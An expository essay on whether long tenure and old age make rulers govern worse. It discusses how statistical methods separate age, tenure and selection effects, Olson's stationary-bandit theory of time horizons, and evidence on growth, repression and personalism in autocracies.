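# How long tenure and old age change the conduct of rulers

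## Telling the effects of tenure, age and selection apart

Political scientists and economists have long asked whether rulers govern worse the longer they hold office, and whether they govern worse as they grow old. "Worse" can mean slower economic growth, harsher repression, more wars or poorer decisions. Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt is often quoted in support of this suspicion. There is also a respectable argument that long tenure can improve government, because a ruler who expects to stay for decades has some reason to plan for decades. Both ideas are hard to test because rulers who have held office for a long time also tend to be older, and to be the ones who managed to keep the job.

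Current cases include Paul Biya, who is 93 and has been president of Cameroon since 1982. He came home in August 2026 from a private stay in Europe, during which rumours spread about his health and his ability to govern, according to GZERO Media's *The world's oldest president returns to his post* (2026). Teodoro Obiang of neighbouring Equatorial Guinea is 84 and has ruled for 47 years. Mutsaka's *Zimbabwe vote to extend president's term underscores the staying power* (2026) adds Alassane Ouattara of Ivory Coast, who began a fourth term at the end of 2025, and Peter Mutharika of Malawi, who was 85 in June 2026. That month Zimbabwe's National Assembly voted to extend the term of Emmerson Mnangagwa, then 83, from five years to seven.

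Ritchie (2026) compiled the ages and tenures of leaders in more than 140 countries for *One in ten people are older than 65*. Outside Africa, Vladimir Putin has been in office for 27 years and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan for 24, by that count. Democracies also have old leaders (Donald Trump and Brazil's Lula da Silva are both past 80), but none of the 25 liberal democracies in the data has a leader who has served more than ten years. So comparing long-serving rulers with short-serving ones largely means comparing autocracies (countries whose voters cannot remove the ruler in a fair election) with democracies.

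Tenure here means the number of years a leader has held the top office without a break. Applying this definition takes some judgement. Mutharika was president from 2014 to 2020 and won the office back in 2025, so his tenure is about a year, although he had served six years before that. Putin's 27 years in power include four as prime minister, and a researcher who thinks the presidency was the top office throughout would count his tenure from 2012.

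A cohort is a group of people born around the same time, who therefore met the same events at the same stage of life. A ruler who was 20 in 1945 and one who was 20 in 1990 may govern differently at 70 because of the events they lived through, not because of their age. A selection effect is a difference between long-serving and other rulers that comes from who survives in office, not from how holding office changes them.

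### Age and tenure rise together

Suppose a ruler takes office in 1990 at age 45, and his police jail far more journalists in 2010 than in 2000. By 2010 he is ten years older and has ruled for ten years longer, so either could explain the change. Better records of his rule would not separate the two, because his age always equals his tenure plus 45, and any pattern that fits one fits the other equally well. The change could also be due to differences between the world of 2000 and the world of 2010 that have nothing to do with him.

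Comparing different rulers can separate age from tenure. A ruler who took office at 45 in 1990 and one who took office at 65 that year had both served ten years by 2000, but one was 55 and the other 75. The comparison is between different people, though, and a country that installs a 65-year-old probably differs from one that installs a 45-year-old. The older ruler also belongs to an earlier cohort and may have come to power by another route.

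Researchers usually deal with such differences through fixed effects, a statistical method that removes stable differences between countries, years or leaders and keeps only the variation within each. Leader fixed effects in effect subtract each ruler's average from his yearly figures. A ruler who was brutal from his first day then affects the estimate only if he becomes more or less brutal. Year fixed effects remove whatever all rulers shared in a given year, such as a world recession.

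Each of these is sensible. Used together, they wipe out the very thing the researcher wants to measure. Let *a* be the effect of one more year of age and *b* the effect of one more year in office, both working in a straight line. A ruler's age is the current year minus his birth year, and his tenure is the current year minus his entry year, so:

*a* × age + *b* × tenure = (*a* + *b*) × current year − *a* × birth year − *b* × entry year

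The term with the current year in it is the same for every ruler alive to govern in that year, and the year effects absorb it. The birth year and the entry year never change for a given ruler, so his leader effect absorbs both. Nothing remains from which to estimate *a*, or *b*, or even their sum. Ten thousand more rulers would not change this. (Statistical software will often print a number anyway, after dropping one of the year effects to make the sum work.)

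A model with year effects can still detect conduct that holds steady for fifteen years and then deteriorates, because the change comes at a different date for each ruler. Researchers can also test whether autocrats change faster than democrats, provided they apply the same year effects to both. When a ruler returns to office, as Mutharika did, tenure resets while age keeps rising, which helps separate the two, but the estimate then depends on a handful of comebacks. *No country for old men* (Jong-A-Pin and Mierau 2011) includes country, year and dictator effects in one model of ageing and growth, so any age effect it found must rest on something other than a linear trend.

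Another approach is regression discontinuity, which compares narrow winners with narrow losers. Who wins a very close election is almost a matter of chance, so places where a candidate of 70 narrowly beat one of 50 should on average resemble places where the older candidate narrowly lost, in everything except who won. The section on military force describes a study built on close elections. The method needs honest vote counts, so it can't be used to study Obiang. It also measures the effect of electing an older person, who brings an older cohort's memories and usually a longer career, which is not quite the same as the effect of growing older in office.

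### Who is still there in the twentieth year

Suppose 100 rulers take office in the same year. Half are harsh and score 8 on a ten-point scale of repression, and half are mild and score 2. Their scores never change, but about 5 per cent of the harsh rulers lose office each year, against about 11 per cent of the mild ones.

| Year in office | Harsh rulers left | Mild rulers left | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
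| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 32 | 17 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 6.8 |

A researcher who plots repression against tenure will see a steady climb from 5.0 to 6.8 and may well conclude that power corrupts. Here it has corrupted no one. The mild rulers simply left. (Had mild rulers been the better survivors, the same plot would suggest that office civilises people.)

Leader fixed effects remove the false trend that appears when rulers don't change but some kinds last longer than others, because they compare each ruler only with his own average. They don't remove the bias that arises when a ruler's survival depends on how he changes. If dictators who loosen their grip tend to fall within a year or so, the records will contain many years of tightening and few of loosening, and subtracting averages won't restore the missing years.

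For economic growth, the bias from selection is probably small. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated that when growth is one percentage point lower, the chance that the leader changes that year rises by half a percentage point, from a base rate of about one in six. Growth five points below normal therefore raises the risk from roughly 17 per cent to 19. As a result, leaders who last look better than they are, but in the paper's simulations the distortion was tiny at the average tenure of about six years. It would be rash to assume the same for repression, where what a ruler does bears much more directly on whether he keeps his job.

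### Why non-democracies choose old rulers

Magni Berton and Panel (2017), in *Strategic gerontocracy*, argued that non-democratic systems prefer to select old rulers because they bring a change of power sooner. Their reasoning, set out in *Elderhood and compliance* (2014), is that nobody knows in advance whether a new ruler will turn out well, and without elections only death or revolt can remove him. A cautious person choosing a ruler therefore tries to avoid the worst case, a hated ruler who stays for forty years, and the simplest way to do so is to pick someone too old to rule that long.

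Their best example is the papacy. Popes since 1503 have been 64 on average when elected, compared with 55 for American presidents since 1789. The average pontificate has lasted about ten years. *Alternation through Death* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2018) also uses the doges of Venice, who were elected for life and took office at 68 on average, while European kings of the period started at 33. Kings inherit the throne, so that comparison makes the theory look a little stronger than it is. The Soviet Union fits fairly well too. By their count, Stalin took power at 44 and his successors at 62 on average.

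The theory covers rulers whom somebody chose. Magni Berton and Panel concede that there are few ways to stop a young dictator from seizing power. Obiang, for example, was 37 when he took over in a coup. Autocracies therefore have at least two kinds of ruler: elderly ones whom a party or a college of electors chose partly because they had few years left, and younger ones who seized power and can hold it for a very long time. A comparison of long-serving and short-serving autocrats may largely reflect this difference in how they came to power.

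An old ruler also changes how other people behave. In data on 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, Magni Berton and Panel found violent rebellion less likely under older leaders in dictatorships, though not in democracies. They think opponents who expect the ruler to die soon would rather wait than fight. If so, an ageing dictator might jail fewer rebels without having mellowed, because fewer people rebel.

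According to Magni Berton and Panel's *Gerontocracy in a comparative perspective* (2021), age and experience are linked in democracies because voters favour experienced candidates, which lengthens careers and raises the average age of politicians. Their review of the research found no sign that ageing leaders perform better in office.

### Whether it matters who rules

Separating these effects matters only if leaders change how their countries fare. This is hard to check because bad economies help to bring leaders down, so comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of leader mixes cause with effect. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. Of the 105 national leaders who did so between 1945 and 2000, 28 were assassinated. The other 77 died of illness or accident, at times unrelated to the economy, and 57 of those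 cases had usable growth figures.

For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year itself. Growth tended to shift more, up or down, around these deaths than it did in the same country at other times, with the variance of the shifts 31 per cent above normal. From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six of his peers) adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. China is the famous case, with growth of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. The statistical support is decent but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, the probability of so large a result would be just under 6 per cent on one of the two main tests and just under 2 per cent on the other.

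The effect came from autocrats. For the 29 in the sample, a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, and the effect was clearest in the nine regimes without political parties. Jones and Olken found no effect for the 22 democrats. This contrast would make sense if rulers matter most where nobody can overrule them, but it shouldn't carry much weight. It rests on twenty-odd deaths on each side, and it reversed when Johnson and colleagues re-ran the analysis on a later version of the same growth data. In the re-run, democrats mattered and autocrats did not, as Easterly and Pennings (2017) note in *Shrinking dictators*.

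Even if leaders matter, work by Easterly and Pennings suggests that we mostly can't tell which ones are good for growth. They adapted a method that researchers use to rate schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. They put the spread in leaders' true contributions at about 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, close to Jones and Olken's figure, but the year-to-year noise in growth is about 4.6 points, which hides most leaders' contributions. Of 646 leaders who served at least three years, only 44 had a contribution they could distinguish from zero, and Deng Xiaoping was not one of them.

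The average growth rate during a leader's time in office, which newspapers and obituaries tend to quote, is a poor estimate of the leader's contribution to growth. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew each leader's true contribution, this estimate was off by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for the assumption that all leaders are identical.

Good and bad luck average out over a thirty-year tenure, but the ruler's effect becomes hard to separate from the country's. Researchers normally allow for a country's underlying growth by subtracting its average. Biya accounts for about two-thirds of the years in Cameroon's average, so subtracting it removes about two-thirds of Biya's own effect. The same goes for Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. For long-serving rulers whose countries also had many years under other leaders, the estimates are at both extremes. Lee Kuan Yew, who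 served 30 years in the data, is estimated to have added about two percentage points a year to Singapore's growth, while Mobutu Sese Seko, who served 31, is estimated to have reduced Congo's by about two.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, counted the autocrats who presided over unusually high or low growth in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Those with unusually high growth appeared about as often as would be expected by chance, while those with unusually low growth appeared significantly more often. Rizio and Skali then compared growth in the years just before and after each ruler took power, using a form of regression discontinuity in which the cutoff is a date instead of a vote count. This is weaker than using close elections, because a coup or a crisis often falls on the same date. Growth under the apparently good autocrats was no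 higher than just before they took power, and it fell under the bad ones.

Some of that fall is suspect because Rizio and Skali first sorted the rulers by economic growth during their time in office, and a group chosen for low growth will tend to look worse than whatever came before. But the same sorting should have produced a rise for the good autocrats, and it didn't, so the lack of a rise is the more persuasive half of the result.

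These studies assume that a ruler doesn't change. Jones and Olken's model holds each leader's quality constant for life, so it can detect a difference between Mao and Deng but not between Mao in 1950 and Mao in 1976. They did run one direct check on tenure. If long rule does cumulative damage, growth should recover more when a ruler of thirty years dies than when a ruler of three years does. But neither the dead leader's age nor his tenure detectably predicted the change in growth, among autocrats or among leaders in general. They published no figures for this, so a reader can't tell whether the effect was precisely estimated to be near zero or was too small to detect with 57 deaths. The successor may also be part of the explanation. *When Dictators Die*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that an autocrat's regime usually survives his death in office, and a recovery would be hard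 to see if the next ruler governs through the same party and police.

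## Time horizons: how expected years in power affect economic policy

Jones and Olken asked whether it mattered how long a leader had ruled before he died. Economists have given more thought to a ruler's time horizon, which is how much longer he expects to be in power and so to gain from decisions made now. Their basic prediction is that a ruler with a long horizon will treat the economy better, out of self-interest.

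### Why a thief might protect his victims

The best-known version of this argument, in Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), began with a puzzle about the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang. In the 1920s Feng used his army to put down bandits in the territory he controlled. Warlords like him taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the proceeds, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson asked why anyone would prefer a thief who stayed to one who moved on.

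Olson argued that how much a thief takes depends on what he loses by taking too much. A roving bandit loses nothing, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next gang. He takes all he can carry, and people who expect such raids produce little worth stealing. A stationary bandit holds a territory, keeps other thieves out, and expects to take a share of next year's harvest too. If he takes half the crop and farmers can rely on keeping the other half, they will plant more, and his half will grow too. He also has a reason to protect the people he taxes from murder. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

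The extent of this care depends on the ruler's stake in the country's income, which Olson called his encompassing interest. Suppose a self-interested ruler collects a third of any rise in national income as tax. He will spend one more unit on public goods (things like public order that benefit everyone) only if it raises national income by at least three. He won't build a road that costs 1 and adds 2, though the country would gain from it. He will also raise taxes until a higher rate would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less.

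McGuire and Olson (1998) argue in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a ruler gains from restraint in taxing only if he makes it clear that he will take no more than a given percentage. If farmers think he is about to fall or change his mind, they won't plant an extra field.

All of this depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A farm worth 100 might yield 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects thirty more years in power can collect 150 from it (ignoring that later money is worth less), so he leaves it alone. One who expects only ten more years can collect 50, so he would gain more by seizing the farm. Olson's general rule is that an autocrat who expects a brief tenure gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it will yield while he rules. A stationary bandit near the end of his rule therefore has much the same incentives as a roving one. Succession in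 dictatorships is also uncertain, and Olson concluded that dictatorships would rarely perform well for more than a generation.

The argument assumes that the ruler wants income, has unlimited power, calculates correctly and knows the long-run consequences of his choices. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, find the assumption of full information even harder to accept than rationality, because people hesitate to bring bad news to a ruler they fear (the dictator's dilemma). The argument also assumes that the ruler depends on taxing other people's work, since one who lives on oil can let the rest of the economy decay without losing much income.

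Another assumption is that growth doesn't endanger the ruler. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, cite the economist James Robinson's objection that growth needs secure property and the rule of law, which tend to undermine a dictator's hold on power. Roads built for trade can also help rebels reach the capital. If Robinson is right, a dictator may knowingly hold his country back, however long he expects to rule, and some dictators with a large stake in their economies did preside over collapse. But Millemaci and colleagues point out that Robinson's objection doesn't explain the autocrats who protected property and whose countries grew fast.

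### What an insecure job does to an investment

Suppose a project costs the ruler 1 now and pays him 3 in fifteen years, provided he is still in office to collect. He discounts future money at 3 per cent a year. If his chance of keeping office is *p* each year, then:

value of the payment today = 3 × *p*¹⁵ ÷ 1.03¹⁵

| Chance of keeping office each year | Chance of still ruling in year 15 | Value of the payment today |
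|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.9 |
| 98% | 74% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 21% | 0.4 |

The project is worth its cost in the first two cases but not in the third. It breaks even when the ruler's yearly chance of keeping office is about 95.7 per cent, so fairly small differences in security can decide whether a ruler invests. A ruler with a 10 per cent chance of losing office each year should value the future as a perfectly secure ruler would with a discount rate of 14.4 per cent a year.

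If a third of any extra national income reaches the ruler, a payment of 3 to him corresponds to 9 in extra income for the country. The ruler in the bottom row therefore turns down an investment that would return nine times its cost, or about 16 per cent a year. His refusal makes sense for him because most of the gain would go to other people, and he probably wouldn't be around for his share.

Real rulers are often in that position. In Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009, about 89 per cent of rulers stayed in office from one year to the next, according to Papaioannou and van Zanden. At that rate the payment is worth about 0.3, though a particular ruler may have good reason to think himself safer than average. Papaioannou and van Zanden also note that interest rates in Africa are very high, which shortens everybody's horizon. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the payment would be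 worth only 0.7 even to a ruler certain to stay in office.

The example leaves out anyone the ruler cares about. A king who expects his daughter to inherit will put some value on money that arrives after his death, and Olson thought dynasties would have longer horizons. Millemaci and colleagues cite some support for this from a 2017 study by Besley and Reynal-Querol, which found faster growth under hereditary leaders, but only where constraints on the ruler were weak. Hereditary leaders made up 6.4 per cent of that sample, so the finding rests on fairly few cases.

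### Growth under ageing dictators

Jong-A-Pin and Mierau built a model in which a dictator's reign can end because he dies or loses power. He has to spread the country's resources over a reign of unknown length, as a retired person does with savings. If either risk rises, his horizon shortens and growth falls. In this model, even an 80-year-old dictator with perfect judgement would run the economy down, because he has less reason to save resources for later.

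A study of dictators from 116 countries found that economic growth fell as the dictators aged. The result held under different definitions of dictatorship and after accounting for how long each man had already ruled.

The country, year and dictator fixed effects in this test remove any steady effect of age, but the theory predicts an effect that grows as a dictator gets older. An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so it rises far more between 75 and 85 than between 45 and 55. If that risk drives a dictator's conduct, his conduct should change more in the later decade. Growth would then change by different amounts under two dictators who ruled through the same years at different ages, and the fixed effects would not remove that difference.

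Even a clear pattern of this kind wouldn't show that the time horizon was responsible. Strokes and dementia also become much more common at these ages, and a dictator with a failing mind might damage the economy without considering how long he has left. The clearest test would be a dictator who learns at 50 that he has a fatal illness and stays lucid until he dies, but such cases are probably rare.

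There are also reasons to expect the effect to be modest. Magni Berton and Panel found evidence that older dictators face less violent rebellion. A dictator's risk of overthrow may therefore fall as his risk of death rises, so that his total risk of losing office rises more slowly than his risk of death. Jones and Olken found no link between a leader's age at death and the subsequent change in growth, which is weak evidence that the effect is small.

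### Growth, inflation and institutions over a long tenure

Papaioannou and van Zanden looked at years already served instead of age. They followed 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009, where 40 leaders stayed for more than twenty years and 12 for more than thirty. In the 2012 version of their work they proposed a "dictator's cycle", in which a new dictator may do some good at first but turns from a stationary bandit into a roving one as his horizon shrinks. Their examples are Félix Houphouët-Boigny in Ivory Coast, Mobutu in Zaire, Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and Mugabe in Zimbabwe. In all four countries, income per person held up fairly well in the early years and later fell dramatically.

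To go beyond four cases, they used system GMM (generalised method of moments), which addresses two problems with ordinary regression. A country's growth depends partly on how rich it already is, and its wealth reflects the same lasting traits that affect its growth now, which biases the results. Investment and growth may also affect each other. System GMM uses earlier values as stand-ins, with past levels of investment predicting its current change and past changes predicting its current level.

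Each additional year in office was associated with annual growth 0.13 percentage points lower. If the effect is linear, twenty years in office would lower annual growth by 2.6 points. That is more than the sample's average growth of 1.56 per cent, and more than Jones and Olken's estimate of what a leader one standard deviation better than average adds. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) reports that autocracies with working institutions grew by 2.31 per cent a year on average, while personalist ones, where power rests with the ruler personally, grew by 1.37 per cent. The 2.6-point effect is well over twice that gap.

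The estimate fell to about 0.09 points when Papaioannou and van Zanden added Latin American countries, and to slightly less when they used five-year averages. Twenty years in office would then reduce annual growth by about 1.8 points, which is still a lot. The effect was only a little weaker after 1991, when many African countries began holding contested elections.

Institutions also got worse the longer a ruler stayed in power. Papaioannou and van Zanden put the loss after 20 to 25 years at about one point on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (strongly autocratic) to +10 (strongly democratic). That seems too low on their own estimates. Their model carries about 83 per cent of one year's score into the next, so the yearly losses accumulate to between three and four points after twenty years.

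Inflation also rose with tenure, with stronger statistical support than for growth, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. An extra year of tenure adds 0.0575 to the logarithm of inflation. If this is the same variable that averages 0.12 in the paper's summary statistics, twenty years would add nearly ten times the average.

It is unclear how much of this is an effect of tenure, because the method allows for growth's influence on investment, trade, schooling and inflation, but not for its influence on how long leaders stay in office. This may not matter much for the growth results, since the bias is probably small and makes long-serving leaders look better than they should. It matters a great deal for the results on institutions, because a ruler who packs the courts and closes newspapers lowers his country's score and also makes himself harder to remove. Long tenure and bad institutions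 would then go together even if tenure had no effect.

The regressions also leave out the ruler's age and have no leader fixed effects, so the 0.13 points may include the effect of growing old and differences between rulers who last and those who don't. Ordinary regressions with country fixed effects also gave a negative estimate, so lasting differences between countries probably don't fully explain the result.

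The results also do not establish a cycle. Finding a turning point would require a regression with both years in office and the square of that number, but when Papaioannou and van Zanden included both, the two were too closely correlated to give useful results. A downward line fits a ruler who starts well and turns predatory, but it also fits one who does a little more harm every year from the start.

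Another problem with the shrinking-horizon explanation is that rulers lost office at nearly the same rate however long they had ruled. A ruler with an 89 per cent chance of staying in office each year can expect about eight more years, whether he is in his first year or his twentieth. On average, then, horizons in this sample didn't shrink. They may still have shrunk for individual rulers, because insecure rulers tend to leave early, which could keep the average risk flat even if it rose for each ruler who remained. But blaming slow growth on shrinking horizons requires evidence that this happened.

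Some of the more detailed results fit the theory and others don't. Long tenure had no detectable effect on growth in oil producers, as one would expect if their rulers never depended on the rest of the economy. The effect also largely disappeared in countries with a long history of statehood, where older institutions may restrain the ruler. But Papaioannou and van Zanden had expected the cycle in military regimes and monarchies, where power is more personal, and the effect on growth was strongest in single-party regimes. After finding this, they suggested two plausible explanations, that military rulers, who lasted 3.6 years on average, don't stay long enough to do this kind of damage, and that monarchs enjoy more legitimacy.

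The journal version, *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), attributes the decline to the dictator's dilemma and to a "winner effect", a change in the dictator's personality. Its abstract no longer mentions a shrinking horizon, although the main findings on growth, inflation and institutions point in the same direction as before. If the same pattern fits either explanation, it can't be strong evidence for one over the other.

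### Whether autocrats govern for the long term

Some evidence on corruption appears to favour long horizons. Papaioannou and van Zanden take a 2010 study by Chang and Golden to imply that rulers with longer horizons are less corrupt. The study found more corruption in personalist regimes and monarchies than in military and single-party ones.

This is an odd conclusion given how long these rulers stay in power. In the African and Near Eastern data, monarchs ruled for 11.4 years on average, single-party rulers for 9.1 and military rulers for 3.6. If rulers' expectations are anything like these averages, monarchs had the longest horizons and were among the more corrupt. The argument works better if it is about the horizons of organisations rather than of individual rulers. A party or an officer corps usually outlives its leader, and its members may restrain him because they will have to live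 with the results of his decisions. In that case, giving a ruler more years in power would do little to reduce corruption.

Millemaci and colleagues started instead from the fact that growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies. Economists call this the autocratic gamble, because an autocrat's country may boom, as South Korea did, or collapse. One possible reason is that some autocrats care about their people's long-term welfare and others only about themselves. If so, the caring ones should also do better on health, education and other things that a selfish ruler might neglect.

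They combined several such indicators into one index of "long-term benevolence" for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019, using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that extracts what the indicators have in common. Democracies scored more than 0.85 of a standard deviation higher than autocracies in every decade, after allowing for a wide range of other differences between countries. Whatever threshold one chooses on the index, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies scored above it. If autocracy were a gamble that sometimes produced exceptionally benevolent government, there should be a group of autocracies at the top of the index, but there was no such group.

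Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast growth in some autocracies probably comes from the regime's self-interest. This fits Olson's theory quite well, since a stationary bandit will build up whatever he can tax and has little reason to care for people who will never repay the cost. Their finding doesn't show that autocrats have short horizons, because a ruler could plan forty years ahead for his own revenue and still score badly.

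The index is a limited guide to motives because it is based on outcomes, and a well-meaning ruler with a weak civil service may achieve very little. It also compares political systems rather than early and late years under the same ruler. It therefore provides some evidence against the idea that security in office makes autocrats benevolent, but little evidence about whether a particular autocrat gets better or worse with time.

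### Years served and years expected

Millemaci and colleagues also describe a 1996 study by Clague and co-authors, who related autocrats' tenure to the security of property rights. One of their indicators was the share of a country's money that people keep in bank deposits and other forms that depend on contracts, instead of in cash. Clague and co-authors treated long tenure as a sign of a long horizon, and expected long-serving autocrats to achieve better outcomes. Papaioannou and van Zanden, in their 2012 version, used much the same measure of tenure but treated long tenure as a sign that the horizon was running out.

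The number of years a ruler has served is a poor guide to how many more he can expect. In 1999 Obiang had ruled Equatorial Guinea for twenty years. He was 57 and would rule for at least 27 more. Biya has now served 44 years and, at 93, can't expect many more. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, whom Ritchie counts as the country's leader, has served far fewer years than either. He is under 50 and may have decades ahead of him.

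If Olson is right, a ruler who expects more years in power should be more careful with the economy. But the years he has already served may make him manage it worse for reasons unrelated to his horizon, such as poorer information or habits he no longer questions. A study that measures only years served will mix these effects. In a dictator who took power young, they could oppose each other for thirty years, since he may become less well informed while he still expects to stay long enough to benefit from investment. Once he is old, his short horizon and his long service would both tend to make policy worse.

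## Entrenchment and repression

Long tenure may also make government worse through entrenchment, the process by which a ruler becomes harder to remove the longer he stays in office. An entrenched ruler has less to fear from his allies and the public, so he can treat both worse, even if his character, health and plans haven't changed.

### Why secure supporters cost less

*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) presents a model of how this could happen. It starts from selectorate theory, in which every leader depends on a winning coalition, the supporters he needs to stay in office. The coalition may be close to half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen generals and officials in a dictatorship. The leader can reward its members with private goods that only they enjoy, such as permission to take bribes, and can also provide public goods that everybody enjoys,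 such as schools and free speech. Private goods cost less when fewer people have to receive them, so leaders with small coalitions rely on them more.

Melnick and colleagues assume that a new leader takes years to decide which supporters to keep, whereas earlier versions of the theory assumed that he does so as soon as he takes power. While seeking power, he accepts help from anyone who offers it. Once in office, he prefers supporters he likes and trusts, but at first he can't tell who they are because they all try to please him. He also tells all of them that he likes them until he dismisses them. Each year he identifies a few he doesn't like and replaces them.

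Let *s* be the share of possible supporters whom the leader likes, and *q* his yearly chance of spotting any one of the others. After *t* years in power:

yearly risk that he drops a supporter = *q*(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)ᵗ ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)ᵗ]

If a ruler likes half of his supporters and identifies 20 per cent of the others each year, a supporter's risk of removal is 10 per cent at the start, 5 per cent after five years and 2 per cent after ten, when the ruler likes about 90 per cent of his coalition. Fidel Castro's first government shows the early part of this process. Of the 21 ministers he appointed in 1959, two were out by the end of that year, and he replaced four more in 1960.

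This matters because a supporter's loyalty depends partly on what he expects to receive later. Suppose a place in the coalition pays him 1 a year, and he discounts future money at 5 per cent. His future in the coalition would be worth 6 to him if his risk of losing the place were always 10 per cent a year, and 14 if it were always 2 per cent. (Both figures ignore the chance that the leader himself falls.) Someone with 14 to lose will put up with more before he joins a plot, so the leader can pay him less now. In the model, the leader cuts rewards by less than he could get away with, so he spends less on his supporters and is also less likely to fall.

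Public goods such as schools please the leader's supporters, who use them too, and give everyone else less reason to revolt. But supporters who have a lot to lose will put down a revolt, and people who know this are less likely to start one. The leader then has less need to keep the public content, so he cuts public goods, and private goods make up a larger share of what he still provides.

In this model, the public becomes worse off because the supporters' time horizon lengthens. The leader's character doesn't change, and his own horizon plays no part because he is assumed to think only one period ahead. Olson, by contrast, expected a ruler with a long horizon to govern better. The model leaves out the leader's age. A man of 85 can't credibly offer anyone twenty more years of bribes, so by the same reasoning his supporters should become less loyal near the end, and he should have to pay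 them more.

### How large the effect is

Melnick and colleagues tested the model on 165 countries, including democracies, between 1970 and 2019. They used country and year fixed effects and controlled for income, population, growth, natural resources and the size of the winning coalition in the previous year. Most of their measures come from V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate countries. They measured private goods by public-sector corruption and public goods by equal access to public services. Total benefits are the sum of these two measures and freedom of assembly.

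The changes in the table are measured in standard deviations. The last column compares a fairly small coalition (0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1) with a fairly large one (0.8).

| Outcome | From a leader's first year to his tenth | From the smaller coalition to the larger |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits | −0.13 | +1.0 |
| Public goods | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Private goods as a share of both | +0.1 | −0.25 |
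| Freedom of assembly | −0.2 | +1.2 |

All four effects of tenure are small and go in the direction the model predicts. Freedom of assembly falls the most over ten years in office, but it changes about six times as much with coalition size. Restrictions on the press rise by about 2 points on Freedom House's 100-point scale over ten years, compared with a change of about 17 points for the difference in coalition size. Torture also becomes more common with tenure.

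The Political Terror Scale, a broader measure of state violence, does not confirm that repression grows with tenure. It grades countries from one to five on political imprisonment, torture and killing, using yearly human rights reports, and scores hardly changed as rulers stayed longer in office. The estimate is fairly precise, and a change of more than about an eighth of a point between the first year and the tenth would be hard to reconcile with it. The evidence of growing repression therefore comes from the experts' ratings of assembly and torture and from Freedom House's press scores.

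The main results don't use leader fixed effects, so they could partly reflect which leaders stay in power longest. When Melnick and colleagues repeated the analysis with leader effects, the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained significant, so those two can't be due to harsh leaders outlasting mild ones. The other results kept the same direction but lost significance, which is not surprising when the average leader serves only about four years.

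The check was possible because they measured tenure by its logarithm, which rises quickly at first and then flattens, rather than as a straight line. Using the logarithm also means assuming that about 30 per cent of the change in a leader's first decade comes between his first year and his second, and that his whole second decade adds only the same amount as that one year. The data may well have this shape, but the paper doesn't show that a logarithm fits better than other curves.

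The measures also have weaknesses. A country where everyone gets equally poor schools could score well on equal access to public services. When Melnick and colleagues used government spending on health, education and defence instead, they found that spending also fell with tenure, but not significantly.

Controlling for coalition size may also hide part of the effect of long rule. If a president spends ten years reducing the number of people he needs to please, some of the resulting damage will be attributed to his small coalition rather than to his tenure. Melnick and colleagues acknowledge that leaders change their institutions while in office. Seeing how much this happens requires looking at how one person accumulates power.

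### How rulers gather power

In 1999 the political scientist Barbara Geddes made personalist rule a category of dictatorship alongside military and party regimes, and gave each regime one label for its whole life. According to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships*, another political scientist, Milan Svolik, objected that the categories overlap and make it hard to say when a party dictatorship has become a personal one. Fixed labels also can't be used to study the effects of tenure, because they don't change while a ruler is in office.

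Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz later replaced the label with eight questions about each dictator in each year. Four concern the party and the civilian government:

- whether people need to be personally loyal to him to get office
- whether he has founded a new party to support him
- whether he controls appointments to the party's executive committee
- whether that committee is absent or simply approves his decisions

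The other four concern the security forces:

- whether he personally controls the security services
- whether he promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire
- whether he has created his own guard or militia
- whether he has imprisoned or killed officers without a fair trial

A statistical model then combines the answers into a personalism score from 0 to 1, treating some answers as stronger signs of personalism than others.

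In Svolik's account, the only serious way a dictator's allies can stop him from taking more power is to threaten a coup. Coups are dangerous for those who attempt them, so allies may let a small power grab pass. If the power grab puts a loyal man in charge of the capital's garrison, their next threat will be less believable. A dictator can also gain power when his allies try to remove him and fail. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue in *The Rush To Personalize* that personalism can therefore surge after a failed coup instead of growing at a steady rate.

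Escribà-Folch and Timoneda found that, on average, personalism rises quickly in a dictator's first years and more slowly after about twenty years. Most dictators who personalize power begin by appointing loyalists, usually within a year of taking office. Some go much further later. Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay was filling civilian posts with loyalists by his third year but didn't fully control his party's decisions until his thirteenth.

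This average exaggerates how much a typical dictator changes. Half of the dictators in the data had lost office within about five years, so the figures for later years describe the minority who lasted longer, and they may have lasted because they gathered power. Of the 466 dictators, 93 took none of the eight steps. Among these, Leonid Brezhnev ruled the Soviet Union for 18 years and Sangoulé Lamizana ruled what is now Burkina Faso for 14, but the other 91 averaged 2.7 years.

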